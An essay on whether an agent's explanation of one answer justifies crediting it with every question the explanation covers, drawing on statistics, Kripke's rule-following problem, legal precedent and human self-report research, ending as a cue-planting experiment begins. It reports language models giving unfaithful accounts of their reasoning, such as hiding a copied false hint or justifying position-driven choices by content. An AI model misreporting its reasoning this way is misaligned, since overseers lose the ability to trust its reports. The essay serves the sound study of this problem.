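# Can an agent's explanation of one answer be trusted for every question it covers?

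## What can an explanation tell us about questions nobody asked?

People often judge what someone can do from a single answer and the explanation that comes with it. Suppose a pupil multiplies 23 by 47, writes 1,081, and explains that 23 times 7 is 161, 23 times 40 is 920, and together they make 1,081. The same steps work for any two whole numbers, so a teacher who hears them will normally assume that the pupil can also work out 36 times 58 and many other products that nobody has set. This relies on the pupil really having worked this way, rather than copying the result from a neighbour and reciting the method from the textbook. It also relies on the pupil working this way on the other products, including the long and tedious ones. The teacher has seen neither.

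The same problem arises with AI systems, which readily explain their answers at length. In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) describe the problem mathematically. They define a test of whether an agent understands a subject, calculate how much shorter the test becomes if the examiner gives credit for questions that an explanation covers, and state what the examiner has to assume.

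Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a reason for trusting an explanation beyond the question asked. Competence is laborious to observe because we see only a small part of someone's past performance, mostly under routine conditions. Asking for the principle behind an answer is quicker and, in their view, more reliable, since two people with the same record may handle a new case differently. On this account, judging that a student has understood a principle means predicting that the student will succeed on new problems. Exams depend on similar reasoning. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that American school exams such as the SAT contain only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, and that they work because people need real understanding to score well. The same reasoning may fail for an AI system that understands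 concepts differently from the way people do.

### The terms

The *agent* is the person or AI system that answers the questions. The *scope* is the set of questions on which an examiner judges the agent, together with the probability that each comes up. A *procedure* is a definite method that yields an answer for every question it applies to, such as an algorithm, a formula or a lookup table. The agent's *explanation* is its statement of the procedure it says it used to reach an answer, and the *covered questions* are those in the scope to which that procedure applies.

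The teacher's two unseen conditions are the *claim of use*, the assumption that the agent used the procedure it names, and *reliable application*, the assumption that the agent would use that procedure on every covered question. A *departure* is a covered question on which the agent's answer differs from what the stated procedure gives. The method gives 2,088 for 36 times 58, so if the pupil answers 2,078, that question is a departure, whether the error came from a slip, a shortcut or a guess.

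*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a next-token predictor. The model computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to follow a stretch of text, adds one, and repeats. In 2022 researchers found that such models do much better on word problems when the prompt contains examples with the intermediate steps written out. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%. The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is its *chain of thought*. This text may have contributed to the answer, because the model generates the answer from text that includes it. An *after-the-fact explanation*, which someone requests once the model has answered, cannot have contributed to that answer.

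Even a chain of thought may misdescribe where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the sides add up to 30. If the question also contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", the model may copy that line and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from.

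An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and the one that ends in 32 is not. Barez and colleagues require that the answer depend on the stated steps and that no critical cause be missing. A correct account of the causes that matter is enough, without a transcript of every internal computation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but do not strictly require it, since a model can itself reason badly. If a pupil never carries digits and describes a method without carrying, the explanation is faithful even when the answer is wrong.

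An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call a convincing explanation plausible. They imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could receive. Reading it more carefully would not help, because people who could tell from the text whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and the indirect measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

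One of those indirect measures is *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict the agent's answers to related questions, with or without its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people better predict the model's answers to similar questions. An explanation that doesn't improve the observer's predictions fails this standard.

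### A test by random questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham begin by defining understanding through answers alone. An agent understands a subject if it answers the questions in a given scope well enough. This definition follows the pragmatist tradition in philosophy, which holds that a concept has no content beyond its practical consequences. The scope can be an explicit list of questions or a process that generates them, such as one that draws two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four arithmetic operations. Some questions may be more likely than others, to reflect their importance or difficulty. The scope should also include natural rephrasings, so that an agent cannot pass by fitting itself to one wording.

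A scoring function gives every answer to every question a number between 0 and 1. "I don't know" counts as an answer, and its score depends on the question. For 1 + 1 it may earn nothing; for whether P equals NP, the famous open problem of computational complexity, it earns a high score. An answer that scores exactly 0 is a *ridiculous answer*. The agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

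- Its average score over the scope, with each question weighted by its probability, reaches the *passing grade*, for example 0.7.
- The probability of a ridiculous answer to a randomly drawn question does not exceed a very low cap.

They derive the cap by requiring that an agent have a 95% chance of answering 100 random questions without one ridiculous answer. An agent whose rate of ridiculous answers is *r* does this with probability (1 − *r*)^100, so *r* may be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.00051. They print 0.00052 and use that figure from then on, which allows about one ridiculous answer in 1,900. No finite number of questions could confirm that an agent meets a cap of zero, and people who understand a subject have odd lapses too.

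Since nobody can ask every question in a scope of any interest, the examiner draws questions independently at random and works out confidence bounds. For an observed average *x* over *n* questions, the bounds are the lowest and highest true averages *y* that satisfy

d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n, where d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The function d, relative entropy, measures how badly a true average of *y* fits an observed average of *x*. The symbol δ stands for the risk of error that the examiner accepts, which is 0.05 in the examples. Asking more questions makes the right-hand side smaller, which brings the bounds closer together.

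The examiner declares that the agent understands if the lower bound on its average reaches the passing grade and the upper bound on its rate of ridiculous answers lies within the cap. The opposite verdict follows if the upper bound on the average falls short of the grade, or if the lower bound on the ridiculous rate exceeds the cap. (Here the examiner uses δ/2 for each bound, because there are two ways to be wrong.) If neither holds there is no verdict, and the examiner needs more questions. These are some of the values that Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate:

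| Questions asked | Bounds on the true average, if the observed average is 0.9 | Upper bound on the ridiculous rate, if no ridiculous answer occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 to 0.962 | 0.0295 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 to 0.924 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 to 0.908 | 0.00030 |
| 100,000 | 0.898 to 0.903 | 0.00003 |

With a passing grade of 0.7, an agent that averages 0.9 has cleared the first condition after 100 questions. The cap is much harder to satisfy, and the case in which nothing goes wrong makes it easy to see why. An agent with a true ridiculous rate of *r* gives *n* clean answers in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^n. The examiner can rule out every *r* for which that probability is below δ, which leaves rates of up to

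1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is close to 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean answers the true rate could still be 0.003, nearly six times the cap, and it takes about 5,760 clean answers to bring the bound down to 0.00052. Ridiculous answers raise the number of questions needed. If the agent gives three, 10,000 questions are too few because the bound is still 0.00094, but 100,000 are enough.

Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and better-known but cruder bound, would be impractical here. Using it, Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that more than ten million questions would be needed. Their version lacks a factor of two that appears in the textbook form, but even the textbook form would require about five and a half million.

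Their rule of thumb is 1,000 questions to measure the average score and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. An AI system can easily answer 10,000 questions, but somebody has to mark the answers. They estimate that human assessment costs $5 to $50 per item. At $10 each, marking 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the examiner has to pay again whenever the questions change or the developer retrains the model.

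### The same test with explanations

Explanations can reduce the number of questions we need to ask an agent. Leyton-Brown and Shoham write that "an explanation is worth a thousand questions", but they accept only an unambiguous procedure of a kind that people regard as authoritative, such as program code, an equation or a precise table. For a factual question, such as whether John works for Acme, they accept a reference to Acme's database of employees.

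They reproduce a ChatGPT session from November 2023 as an example of what does not qualify. They told the chatbot that event B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. Then they asked whether B or C started first, which the facts do not settle. ChatGPT answered B, reasoning that because C ended before B, it must have started after B. When they asked whether it was sure, it reversed the order and gave a new derivation. Neither derivation contained a method that one could apply to the next question.

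Once the agent has given a proper procedure, the examiner splits the scope in two. Let *p* be the probability that a random question is a covered one, and *s* the score that the procedure earns on covered questions. The examiner asks none of these. All the sampling goes to the rest, which makes up a share 1 − *p* of the scope. At the accepted risk of error, the agent's average over the whole scope is then at least

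p × s + (1 − p) × (lower bound on the average over the rest),

and the agent meets the first condition if this sum reaches the passing grade. For ridiculous answers the examiner forms the same kind of sum with an upper bound, putting 1 in place of *s* if the procedure's answers are ridiculous and 0 if they are not. Several procedures contribute one term each. All the uncertainty in the total now comes from the sampled part, and it shrinks in proportion to that part's share.

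An examiner can also run the test as the answers come in, starting with no questions covered. Each time the agent offers a procedure, the examiner removes the questions that procedure covers from the pool and discards any answers already sampled for those questions.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a scope split equally between multiplication and literature questions. The agent states its procedure for multiplication and gets 33% of the literature questions right. The examiner then asks only about literature. Because literature is half the scope, any uncertainty about the literature average is halved in the total. Uncertainty about an average falls roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it by asking more questions would take about four times as many. For the grade, each literature question therefore counts as much as about four questions from the original scope.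 When a rate is close to zero, as with ridiculous answers, uncertainty falls almost in direct proportion to the number of questions, so each literature question counts as about two.

The factor of four owes something to the choice of 33%. When answers are simply right or wrong, an average near one half is the hardest to pin down, and averages near 0 or 1 are easier. An agent with full marks in multiplication and 33% in literature has an overall average of about 0.67, which lies as far above one half as 0.33 lies below it. The two averages are equally hard to pin down, and the halving is the whole effect. An agent that gets 90% in literature has an overall average of 0.95, which ordinary random questions would establish fairly quickly anyway. Each literature question then counts as only about 2.1 ordinary ones. (The agent in the example, incidentally, would miss a passing grade of 0.7. It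 would need 40% in literature.)

The cap requires the most testing, and the reduction in that testing does not depend on such details. If a sound procedure covers half the scope, the examiner needs about 2,880 clean answers on the other half instead of 5,760 on the whole. If explanations covered 99% of the scope, 57 clean answers on the remaining 1% would be enough.

### What the credit assumes

An examiner can ask fifty-seven questions instead of several thousand only if the examiner is justified in skipping the covered questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham name two "substantive assumptions" behind this, the claim of use and reliable application, and call the second the more optimistic. They offer no evidence for either, and the theorem establishes only what follows if both are true.

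Correct answers cannot establish that a system used the explanation it gave. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian laws, as half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measurements. For times in the table, and where friction hardly matters, the two can give the same answers. If LOOK-UP reported using the formula, those answers would be no evidence against the report. Only a question about a time missing from the table would show that the report was false, and an examiner who has already given credit for the questions the explanation covers will not ask one.

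Research on explaining models has an idea close to reliable application. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They do not vouch for this assumption, and they note that it is more useful for refuting an explanation than for confirming one. A suitable counterexample is enough to refute an explanation, but confirming it would require checking a very large number of inputs, possibly all of them, which is the work the examiner hoped to avoid. They also expect every explanation to be wrong on some inputs, because it only approximates the model's real process and so loses information. They therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and over which region of inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

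If they are right, reliable application in its strict form will seldom hold for a language model that describes its own reasoning in words. It is a far safer assumption for an agent whose explanation is a program that the agent then runs. With a cap as low as 0.00052, even rare departures from the explanation could overturn the verdict.

The test with explanations also depends on some less obvious assumptions. The examiner must know which questions a procedure covers, which is simple for multiplication but much harder for a principle of literary criticism. The examiner must also know how probable those questions are, because that probability, *p*, enters every sum. In the example, *p* is assumed to be one half. Finally, no question may fall under two procedures, or the examiner would count its share of the scope twice.

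The final assumption is that a procedure scores equally well on every question it covers. This is true of long multiplication but not of the falling-body formula, which ignores air resistance. In the example of Chen and colleagues, EQUATION gives the correct answer on 76% of the inputs, against 83% for the table. An examiner who saw the formula succeed on a dropped stone and assumed it would always succeed would be badly wrong about feathers, even if the agent used the formula every time. The assumption therefore depends on the quality of the procedure, and the agent's honesty and consistency cannot guarantee it.

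One of the printed conditions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham label Bad-Rid-Exp, also needs a correction. To fail an agent for ridiculous answers, the examiner should add up the shares of the scope on which its procedures give ridiculous answers, then add the lower bound for the rest. The printed condition uses *s*, the procedure's score, where their proof requires *r*, which equals 1 for a ridiculous procedure and 0 for any other. As printed, it therefore counts good scores toward the rate of ridiculous answers. In the example, correct multiplication would add 0.5 × 1 to that rate, nearly a thousand times the cap, and the agent would fail.

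A larger gap concerns reliable application. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that it is harder to relax than the rest of the set-up and promise to discuss how to relax it in their next section, but they don't do so there.

The claim of use is also in some tension with their pragmatism. They hold that probing an agent's internal state adds nothing to what its answers show, yet the claim of use is about that internal state. The arithmetic does not strictly need the claim, because it uses only the score on the covered questions, and an agent that earned this score some other way would deserve the same verdict. But the claim gives a reason to expect that score on questions nobody has asked, whereas without it the explanation only describes a method that exists.

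The two assumptions can therefore fail separately if we judge by the agent's answers. Strictly speaking, an agent that did not use its stated procedure on the question it was asked has not applied the procedure throughout, because the procedure covers that question too. But its answers may still agree with the procedure everywhere, and then crediting it with the procedure does no harm. In the table below, "applied throughout" means that no answer departs from the procedure. Barez and colleagues report the two language model cases from earlier experiments.

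| Procedure used for the answer given? | Applied throughout, judged by answers? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | EQUATION, the imaginary system of Chen and colleagues, states its formula and computes every distance from it. |
| Yes | No | A pupil multiplies 23 by 47 step by step, explains the steps, and guesses when the numbers have six digits. |
| No | Yes | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 partly by means of looked-up patterns, but reports that it added digit by digit and carried. The case belongs here as long as its other sums come out as carrying would make them. |
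| No | No | Experimenters reorder multiple-choice options so that the right answer always stands in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, two early chatbot models, often pick that place and justify the choice by the content of the option. The stated reasons do not depend on the order, but the answers change with it. |

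## Which questions does an explanation cover?

Before examiners can rely on an agent to apply its procedure throughout, they need to know which questions the procedure applies to. Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume that examiners know this. But the pupil who multiplied 23 by 47 explained only how to multiply whole numbers, and did not show where to put the decimal point in 2.3 times 4.7. Suppose that half the scope is multiplication and that one product in ten contains decimals. An examiner who credits the pupil with all of multiplication then leaves 5% of the scope neither tested nor explained. If the pupil's answers to those questions are ridiculous, the true rate of ridiculous answers is nearly a hundred times the cap, and the test will not detect it.

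### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke described a more radical form of this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant another function, called quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

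x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

In Kripke's example, a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but every sum she has done before fits quus as well as it fits plus. Even correct answers to all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 would not show which one she meant.

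She might reply that she learned a general rule. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she has always meant "quount", which gives 5 if the heap was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. If she explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

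Kripke's sceptic grants a speaker perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind, then asks whether any fact about her settles what she meant. An examiner has only some of the agent's answers and a statement of its method. Testing with random questions avoids the problem because the examiner doesn't need to establish which rule the agent follows. If the numbers run up to a million, almost every random sum contains one above 56, so an agent that computes quus instead of addition will almost certainly fail the first one. If the agent's rule goes wrong only on some rare kind of question, the confidence bounds limit how common that kind can be. The problem returns when the examiner stops testing and relies on the explanation.

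Some philosophers reply to Kripke that what people mean by "plus" depends on what they would answer if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two difficulties with this view. The first is that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to add them correctly. An examiner can leave such questions out of scope. The second, more serious difficulty is that someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on this view that is no mistake, because the person means a different function. If an agent's answers define its procedure in this way, no answer can depart from it. Examiners therefore have to take the procedure from the explanation and treat the answers as evidence about whether the agent follows it. The philosopher Jared Warren refines the view by counting only the answers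 people give when clear-headed and requiring the proportion of errors to approach zero as the questions accumulate. But an examiner could measure that proportion only by asking the questions that the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about the individual that settles what he means. We may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases, and his mistakes are rarely bizarre. These conditions closely resemble the passing grade and the cap on ridiculous answers. They also suggest that an examiner may read an explanation as competent people in the field would, so that "multiply" covers whatever teachers count as multiplication. Simon Blackburn objected that a community has also given only finitely many answers, which fit some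 function like quus as well as they fit plus. The practical worry for an examiner is that this reading assumes a shared training. A pupil and a teacher learned arithmetic in much the same way, but a language model learned the words differently and may apply them differently to new cases.

David Lewis preferred plus because it is the more natural function. Adding works the same way for large numbers as for small ones, while quadding changes when the numbers get big. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest hypothesis about their past. That is a problem for a theory of what speakers mean, but not for an examiner, who is an outsider and has to infer it. Choosing the simplest rule that fits is reasonable, though it can mislead, because some correct rules have exceptions. For example, the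 simplest rule that fits the years 1901 to 2099 is that every year divisible by four is a leap year, but 2100 will not be one.

### Reasons and later exceptions

Judges, like agents under test, explain single decisions with reasons that also apply to many other cases. In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that anyone who gives a reason takes on a commitment to apply it to other cases of the same kind. His *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) restates the argument with everyday examples. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that the same forecast would be a reason to carry one on any other day. Someone who gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should not be surprised when a friend asks for a donation to another charity that does the same. The donor may have a good reason to refuse, such as having no money left, but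 owes the friend an explanation. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on the reason.

An explanation covers even more questions if it also gives a reason for its reason. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives in 1965, it objected to such bans because they restrict privacy, and courts could then cite privacy as a ground in cases unrelated to contraception.

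A commitment of this kind is about what the person who gave the reason ought to do, but an examiner needs to know what the agent will do. Schauer illustrates the difference with *Shelley v. Kraemer*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let states enforce agreements that kept homes from buyers of certain races. The Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. Taken literally, this reasoning also covered racist conditions in wills and the use of trespass law to exclude people because of their race, but the Court did not apply it in those cases. Schauer adds that courts may prefer narrow reasons because broad ones restrict their later freedom. An agent that wants to pass the test has the opposite incentive, because the broader its procedure, the fewer questions it has to answer.

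A judge can also state too broad a reason by accident. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, points out that the case at hand tends to look more representative of future cases than it is. Similarly, the question that prompts an agent's explanation can look more representative of the other questions the explanation covers than it is.

Courts can narrow a reason afterwards by *distinguishing* a new case, which means declining to follow an earlier ruling because the facts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a court ruling that anyone who receives trust property without paying for it must give it back if it was transferred in breach of trust. If a later recipient also paid nothing but has used the property as security for a loan, a later court may let that recipient keep it. The only formal limits are that the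 new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add to them, and must still support the result of the old case.

Quus satisfies both limits. It keeps the conditions for addition, adds a condition on the size of the numbers, and agrees with every sum already done. Judges are expected to argue that the new fact matters, but the formal limits alone do not rule out an arbitrary exception. An agent with the same freedom could call every departure from its explanation an exception it had not yet mentioned. The examiner should therefore have the agent commit to which questions its explanation covers before the questioning continues. If the agent later adds an exception, the excepted questions lose their credit and return to the sampling pool.

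### Programs, formulas, tables and principles

Explanations differ in how much they leave for the examiner to decide.

| Explanation | What fixes its coverage | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The inputs for which it returns an answer | How to turn a question in words into an input |
| A formula | Its variables and the stated conditions | Conditions that nobody stated, such as the absence of air resistance |
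| A named table | Its entries | Which edition or date of the table |
| A prose principle | The reader's judgement | Where the principle stops |

In a famous case that illustrates the last row, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling might cover drinks, everything that people consume, all articles for human use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court's reasoning as a whole usually supports one level of generality, but sometimes the level stays unclear.

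In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran into the same difficulty with language models. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation also answered whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed that one compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because it gave no lifespan for either animal. To reduce such disagreement, the researchers told annotators to count a question as covered only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, logically implied an answer.

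Even then, agreement was limited. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators reached 0.504 for yes-or-no questions about general facts and only 0.265 for questions about which of two replies a reader would prefer. The researchers had asked language models to write new questions that the explanations would cover. For the factual questions, annotators judged that the explanations covered only 53% to 59% of the new ones, depending on which models wrote them. An older program that varied the original question without using the explanation did about as well, at 56%, although its questions were less diverse.

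Leyton-Brown and Shoham insist on an unambiguous procedure because the cap on ridiculous answers is so low that misjudging the coverage of even 1% of the scope is too large an error. Nor can the examiner fill the gaps in a vague explanation with a sensible reading, because the agent would then receive credit for the examiner's competence. It is safer to treat a doubtful question as uncovered, since wrongly doing so only adds one more answer to mark, whereas wrongly treating it as covered leaves it untested. If the explanation is a principle stated in prose, however, doubtful questions may make up most of the scope, and the explanation then earns hardly any credit.

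### A rule for leap years

Suppose an examiner asks whether 2024 was a leap year. The agent says yes, and explains that leap years come every four years and that 2024 is divisible by 4. Under the exact Gregorian rule, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or if it is divisible by 400.

If the scope consists of the years from 1601 to 2400, all equally likely, the two versions agree on 794 of them, including 2000 and 2400. They differ on the other six (1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300), which only the loose version counts as leap years. If a wrong answer scores 0, an agent that follows the loose version averages 0.9925, far above the passing grade, but gives ridiculous answers at more than 14 times the permitted rate. An examiner who picks years at random would need about 400 questions to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the six, while an examiner who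 compares the two versions can ask about 2100 straight away.

A more charitable reading of the loose explanation is that the agent knows about the exception for century years and left it out because it made no difference to 2024. In that case the explanation doesn't cover the eight years that end in 00, but it is correct for the other 99% of the scope. The agent's sentence could be either a faulty rule for all 800 years or a sound rule for 792 of them. Stating the exact rule removes this doubt if the agent also names the calendar, since Britain used the Julian calendar until 1752, and 1700 was a leap year in that calendar.

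The rule "round to the nearest whole number" has a different kind of gap. It gives no answer for 2.5, which is equally close to 2 and 3. Schools usually teach students to round it to 3, but the programming language Python rounds it to 2 because it rounds such ties to the even number. One in ten numbers with one decimal place is a tie.

### When the explanation lacks a fact

An explanation can give a clear procedure without determining the answer to every question the procedure applies to. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Someone then asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The same comparison applies, but the explanation does not give the bill's weight. A dollar bill weighs about a gram, so the right answer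 is yes. A model that uses a weight of 2 grams for the bill will answer no, even though it follows the procedure it described.

That answer is wrong without being a departure. An examiner who credited the model with all comparisons of weight would have assumed that it knows the weights as well as the method. Chen, Zhong and colleagues let annotators supply missing facts from human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes for every question would take too long. They acknowledge that this can go wrong. If a model says that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect it to say that pigs can, but a model that does not regard pigs as omnivores may consistently say no. (Some experiments limit the problem by choosing only related questions within a small measured distance of the original.)

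The test works better if the facts are part of the procedure. If the agent says that it compares weights from a specific table of 200 objects, the explanation covers only the 19,900 pairs of those objects. The examiner can then check 200 entries instead of 19,900 answers. If a dollar bill isn't in the table, the explanation doesn't cover questions about it, however well the agent compares weights.

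### Estimating the share and handling overlaps

Sometimes the examiner can calculate the share of questions in the scope that an explanation covers. If each question is equally likely to use any one of the four arithmetic operations, a procedure for all multiplication questions covers exactly a quarter of the scope. Otherwise the examiner can estimate the share by drawing random questions from the scope and deciding, without asking the agent, whether the procedure covers each one.

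Estimating the share of questions that a sound procedure covers adds uncertainty. Suppose the procedure covers 500 of 1,000 sampled questions. The examiner now has two estimates that might be wrong, the share and the rate of ridiculous answers, and can allow each half of the 5% risk. The true share could then be as low as 0.457, and the number of clean answers needed on the remaining questions rises from about 2,880 to about 3,850.

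The examiner can avoid this estimate by drawing questions from the whole scope and asking the agent only those that no procedure covers. For each of the others, the examiner enters the score that the procedure's answer would earn. If the agent applies its procedures reliably, the scores form an ordinary random sample of the whole scope, and 5,760 draws without a ridiculous answer satisfy the cap. If procedures cover half the scope, the agent has to answer only about 2,880 of those questions, the same number as when the examiner knows the covered share exactly. This version also works for procedures that succeed on some questions and fail on others, because every sampled question gets its own score. It saves fewer questions on the average-grade condition, but that condition needs far fewer questions anyway.

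It also prevents double counting when explanations overlap. Suppose the agent explains long multiplication, which covers 50% of the scope, and then explains that a number can be multiplied by ten by writing a zero at the end. If multiplying by ten makes up 5% of the scope, adding the two shares gives 55%, but long multiplication already covers those questions. Subtracting the 5% overlap from that sum gives the correct total of 50%.

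When two methods cover the same question, it matters which one gets the credit only if their answers differ. For 2.5 times 10, long multiplication gives 25, but writing a zero at the end gives 2.50, which equals 2.5. An examiner who removes questions from the pool once an explanation covers them will assign this one to whichever method the agent mentioned first, but the order of mention is poor evidence of which method the agent would use. Unless the agent has said which method takes precedence, the examiner can record the lower of the two scores or ask the agent the question.

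## Did the agent use the procedure it names?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham take a pragmatic view and judge an agent by its answers alone, which leaves little room for asking whether it used the procedure it names. On a strict reading of their view, "the pupil used long multiplication" means only that the pupil would give the answers long multiplication gives. Saying that the pupil used the procedure is then the same as saying that the pupil applies it reliably, so the examiner makes one assumption instead of two.

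### Why the cause of an answer matters

Leyton-Brown and Shoham disagree with Christopher Potts and colleagues, who argued in 2021 for looking at a system's internals because tests are fallible and developers can fit a system to them. An examiner does not need to take sides on what understanding is, because the examiner never sees all of an agent's behaviour. A pupil who calculates 23 times 47 and a pupil who copies 1,081 from a neighbour give the same answer, but they will probably give different answers to 36 times 58 because their first answers had different causes.

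Leyton-Brown and Shoham quote Charles Sanders Peirce's maxim, which identifies a concept with all the practical effects its object might conceivably have. These effects include answers to questions nobody has asked. A pragmatist can therefore treat what happened inside the agent as evidence about those answers without making it part of what "understanding" means. This seems the most sensible way to read the claim that the agent used the procedure it names.

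If an agent names a procedure it did not use, the verdict still holds as long as its real method gives the same answers as the reported one. The verdict is at risk when the agent relied on something that helps with only one question, such as a neighbour's paper, a leaked answer or an answer it happened to remember. Suppose that one explanation in ten names a procedure the agent did not use, and that half of those agents would fail on the covered questions. Then in 5% of cases the agent gets credit it does not deserve. That equals the whole risk of error the examiner accepted, before counting any bad luck in the sampling.

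### People's reports of their own methods

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by at a stall in a shop to judge which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

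In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to steer a later answer. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers in other ways, saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

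Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard such experiments described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using shared theories about what influences people, without direct knowledge of the actual cause. If so, an examiner learns little about how an agent reached its answer from an explanation that an outsider could also have given.

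Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the standard was unfair, because the experimenters had learned that position mattered by comparing many shoppers, whereas each shopper had made one choice. Their objection is reasonable, and it makes the result less worrying for examiners. The claim of use requires an agent to know which steps it took, but not to detect every influence on its answer.

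K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that people can often report those steps, because they can accurately put into words whatever they are attending to at the time. Reports become less reliable once that information has left short-term memory, or when the question asks for causes that the person never attended to. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended having people think aloud during a task, or asking them immediately afterwards what they had thought, and they distrusted later questions about why. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best compared thinking aloud with silent work in 94 studies and found practically no effect on performance. Asking people to explain what they were doing did change their performance, usually for the better. An agent may therefore work more carefully when an examiner demands explanations than it will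 later without them.

Arithmetic gives a better check on such reports, because different methods take different amounts of time. A child who works out 3 + 9 by counting up from 9 needs three counts, so the time should depend on the smaller number. In a study published in 1987, Robert Siegler asked young children after each addition problem how they had solved it. The children reported counting up from the larger number on 36% of trials. On those trials, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in average solution time across problems. On trials where they reported any other method, it explained less than 40%. The children's reports evidently reflected real differences in method.

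People's explanations can also lag behind a change in their procedure. In 1998 Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have calculated, but still said they had added and subtracted. They mentioned the shortcut only later.

Adults' reports also depend on how the question is put. In "Telling Stories", Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft (2001) gave groups of adults different instructions before simple arithmetic. Some suggested that people usually remember the answers, others that people usually work them out. The reports shifted in the suggested direction. In some conditions speed and errors shifted too, so the instructions had at least sometimes changed the methods themselves. For an examiner, the human evidence favours a report made during the work or right after it, in reply to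 a neutral question, and checked against an independent measure such as time taken.

### Planting a cue

Researchers who study language models can control the cause of an answer more tightly than Nisbett and Wilson could. They plant it in the question:

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the answer.
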